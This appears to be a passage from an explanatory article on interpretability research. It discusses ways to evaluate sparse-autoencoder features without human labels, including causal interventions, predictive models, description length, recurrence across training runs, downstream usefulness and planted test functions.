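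The researchers checked such descriptions by having an image generator draw them and measuring how often the feature was more active on a drawing than on a random photograph. Guessing would give 0.5. In Gemma 3, descriptions from the blank picture scored 0.675, descriptions from top photographs scored 0.723 or 0.791 depending on how the researchers marked the active regions, and a combination of the two methods scored up to 0.838. The blank picture removes misleading context, but the model still has to name what the feature adds.

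A successful intervention is easy to overinterpret. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that if turning up a feature makes a model more polite, researchers have found a way to control politeness but haven't shown that the model itself uses the feature to represent it. A failed intervention is also ambiguous. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that switching off one feature may have little effect because other features carry the same information. Turning a feature up avoids that problem but can push the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

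### Predicting the feature's activity

A label is useful if it lets people predict when a feature will be active, but a computer program can make those predictions without one. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. OthelloGPT is a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no tests. The tests were about whose piece is on each square, which move came last and which pieces it flipped.

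In one layer, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the patterns in the trees, by switching off the neurons whose trees included a particular pattern that makes a square legal. For squares away from the centre, the network's probability for the move then fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. In most positions with the pattern, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

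Nobody had to name a neuron, but people chose the tests that the trees could use. Such a choice made a large difference in earlier work on OthelloGPT. When researchers used a simple linear method to read the colour of each piece from the network's activity, they got more than 20% wrong. When they instead read whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose above 99%, because the network represented pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than "black" or "white". A program may therefore fail to predict a feature only because it was given the wrong categories.

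For language models, researchers can avoid some of these choices by using the text itself. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) records which tokens activate a neuron and what context they need, such as "everyone" in a text that also contains "except". It then uses this record to predict the neuron's activity on new text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* uses a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The model predicts that a text will activate a feature if its numbers are close to those of other texts that activate it.

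The small model did little better than guessing, which scores 0.5, except on the strongest tenth of activations, where it scored 0.64 to 0.70. Its scores for features also correlated at only 0.48 with people's success at spotting the odd one out among five texts, compared with 0.84 for a large language model doing the same task. The paper counts this low correlation as a weakness of the small model because it treats human judgment as the gold standard, so the predictor is still tested against human concepts.

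A more powerful program might predict a feature perfectly, but researchers could end up understanding the program no better than the feature.

### Counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle of minimum description length to SAEs. Under this principle, the best description of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits in total. A message could describe a network's activity for one token by listing the active SAE features and their strengths. With 1,024 features, each name takes 10 bits. If 20 features are active and each strength takes 8 bits, the message has 20 × 18, or 360 bits. An SAE with 16,384 features needs 14 bits per name, but if only 12 features are active, the message has 12 × 22, or 264 bits.

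The full count must also include the error that the SAE leaves and the SAE itself:

total = bits for active features + bits for the error + bits for the SAE

An SAE with a separate feature for each of a million tokens would have memorised the data without finding any pattern in it. It would still seem excellent if judged only by how few bits it needs to identify a token, since about 20 would be enough.

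In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explain why saving space might lead to sensible features. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until they have to describe a tree without a sidewalk. They then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so they might as well have had separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

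Their theorem applies when a network's activity is always a sum of at most K features from a set of M, and these features combine freely enough. Under those conditions, no other set can describe the activity exactly with fewer than K features per input, and a set with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. If K is 20, for example, a set with even one feature fewer than M needs 40 or more on some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that real networks have this structure, and real SAEs describe the activity only approximately.

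Counting bits needs no human concepts, but the result depends on the data. If every text mentioned trees and sidewalks together, one feature for both would take fewer bits than two. In an SAE with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. An SAE with 131,072 features had more specific features for these topics. Combining them may have been efficient for the smaller SAE, even though most people would call the feature a jumble.

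The compressed description can also be ordinary text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, in which one language model turns a network's activity into a text and another turns the text back into activity. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so no one has to rate the texts. But the texts contain false claims about the network's input, and these don't become less frequent with training. A text can therefore carry enough information to rebuild the activity and still mislead a reader.

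### Finding the feature again

Researchers should hesitate to treat a feature as something the network represents if it appears only because of the random numbers used to start the SAE's training. To check, they can train another SAE from different random numbers and look for a feature with a similar direction, usually one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data and put their result in the title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found more agreement among them. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied how many features are active at once, while Peng and colleagues varied the SAE's size and training texts.

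| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Features found again |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random start | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Random start | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Random start | About 75% on average |
| *Neighbor Crowding*, 64 active features | Random start | 64% |
| *Neighbor Crowding*, 256 active features | Random start | Almost none |
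| Peng and colleagues, two text-embedding models | Size: 4,096 features against five larger sizes | About 70% in all five |
| Peng and colleagues, same models | Training texts | 26–59% |

The studies used somewhat different rules for a match, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But recurrence clearly depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the network, and if a feature fails to reappear one time, that is weak evidence that it was an accident.

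Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that don't reappear, taken together, still cover much the same part of the network's activity in each SAE, so they aren't pure noise. Similarly, two people can each describe every location on a map even if one uses north and east and the other uses northeast and northwest.

Features that reappear tend to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the features that don't reappear. The recurring features also had better explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 11.3% of their explanations, compared with 38.9% for features that rarely reappeared, while "phrase" appeared in 32.0%, compared with 4.1%.

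A feature with a readable label in one SAE may not recur in another. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's closest counterpart in a second SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

All of these studies retrained the SAE but kept the language model fixed. Finding the same feature in separately trained language models would be stronger evidence, because it would also rule out the possibility that the feature is a quirk of one model.

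### Putting the feature to use

Researchers can also judge a feature by whether it helps with a task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for. For example, they can search thousands of features for ones that predict how many people click on a news headline. For a concept that people can already name, SAEs often do worse than simpler methods. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using SAE features did no better than ones using the model's ordinary activity.

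Peng and colleagues note that an "unknown" concept may be as familiar as "surprise". It was unknown only in the sense that the researcher, who knew what surprise was, didn't know it predicted clicks. Finding an unexpected predictor of this kind isn't evidence that the model has a concept people lack.

The medical features in Holland and colleagues' *Glyph* are a better test of whether a feature can be useful without a name, because a feature can predict disease before anyone knows what it responds to. Searches for such features need to be checked on new data, because some associations can appear by luck. *Glyph* involved about 604,000 pairs of a feature and a disease, so even if only one unrelated pair in a thousand passed by luck, the search would produce about 600 false discoveries. Most of the associations held up in new patients, so luck can't explain most of them.

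If a feature is judged by how well it predicts disease, doctors' categories still determine what counts as a disease. The number of clicks depends less on human concepts, since a computer can count them. But a feature could also predict disease because it responds to a type of scanner that hospitals use for sicker patients. To discover that, researchers would have to find out what the feature responds to, so they would again have to describe it.

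### Planting the answer

With a real feature, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND*, a collection of more than 2,000 artificial functions whose rules they chose themselves. Some functions calculate with numbers, some change strings of letters and others imitate neurons that respond to a concept. A language model can try inputs on a function and then describes its rule.

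GPT-4, the best model tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models are far more capable, so this figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the scoring method is still relevant. For functions on strings, GPT-4's descriptions passed 82% of the time when another model only had to match them to examples, but GPT-4 passed only 23% of the time when it had to write a program that gave exactly the right output.

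A rule such as "reverse the word" is exact, and anyone can check it without worrying about borderline cases. The artificial neurons are different. To make one for "road transport", Schwettmann and colleagues asked a language model whether each word was associated with road transport, and used the probability of a "yes" as the neuron's activity:

| Word | Activity |
|---|---|
| Car | 0.98 |
| Bus | 0.98 |
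| Motorcycle | 0.95 |
| Scooter | 0.54 |
| Bicycle | 0.41 |
| Train | 0.13 |
| Boat | 0.00 |

The researchers know exactly how the neuron works, but a model sets its activity by grading how well each input fits a human concept. Bicycles travel by road, so many people would expect them to score higher than 0.41. "Motor vehicles on roads" might even describe this neuron better than the label the researchers planted.

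Planted functions can show which explanation methods are unreliable, but they can't be used to judge a feature that nobody planted. A method that recovers "road transport" may still miss a concept that its designers would never have thought to include.

### How far the independence goes

Counting bits and looking for recurrence come closest to judging a feature without a human concept, because the human choices they involve, such as a cosine threshold of 0.7, aren't concepts. Counting bits can show that the feature belongs to a compact description of the network's activity, and recurrence can show that it wasn't an accident of one training run, but neither shows what the feature responds to.

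*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports features that were active on so much text that their activity seemed spurious, although their labels didn't indicate this. Suppose one such feature turned up in every SAE and shortened the description, and removing it damaged the model's predictions. Researchers would have good reason to keep studying it, but an engineer still wouldn't know what the feature's activation meant or whether it was worth monitoring.

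The same paper found five features related to coffee in a single layer. Their labels were too similar to show how the features differed, so a causal test might reveal more than further labelling. If turning up one feature made the model write about cafés and turning up another made it write about plantations, researchers could tell the two apart, but they would be using the human concepts of a café and a plantation to do so.

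Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove this dependence, because the models learned their categories largely from human text. A model that matches a description to a set of outputs can only use distinctions it has learned. It may recognise some that an individual person would miss, but its agreement with a label isn't evidence independent of human culture.

Recurrence may have a similar problem. Peng and colleagues compare recurring features with the concepts that essentially all languages have words for, such as "river", "knee" and "red". They suggest that any economical system for describing the world may be pushed toward certain shared concepts. But the features may instead recur because people wrote all the training texts, which reflect how people already divide up the world. Training SAEs on different collections of human writing can't show which explanation is right.

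Game-playing networks could help, since AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. If several such networks, trained separately, developed the same features, human writing couldn't be the cause. Humans invented the rules of chess, but the networks would have had to find the useful patterns on their own.

| Test | What a good result can establish | What it can't establish | Where human concepts come in |
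|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature | The feature can influence a behaviour | That the model normally uses it to represent a particular concept | The choice of behaviour and the description of the effect |
| Predicting its activity | The activity follows a pattern in the chosen inputs | That people could understand the pattern | The categories given to the predictor, or human scores used to check it |
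| Description length | The feature is part of an economical description | That it responds to a single thing | Through human-made training data |
| Recurrence | The feature isn't an accident of one training run | That it is important or understandable | Through human-made training data |
| Usefulness | The feature helps to predict an outcome on new data | Why it helps | The choice of outcome and the search for misleading shortcuts |
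| Planted functions | An explanation method can recover known rules | What a real feature responds to | The choice of rules and some of the functions themselves |
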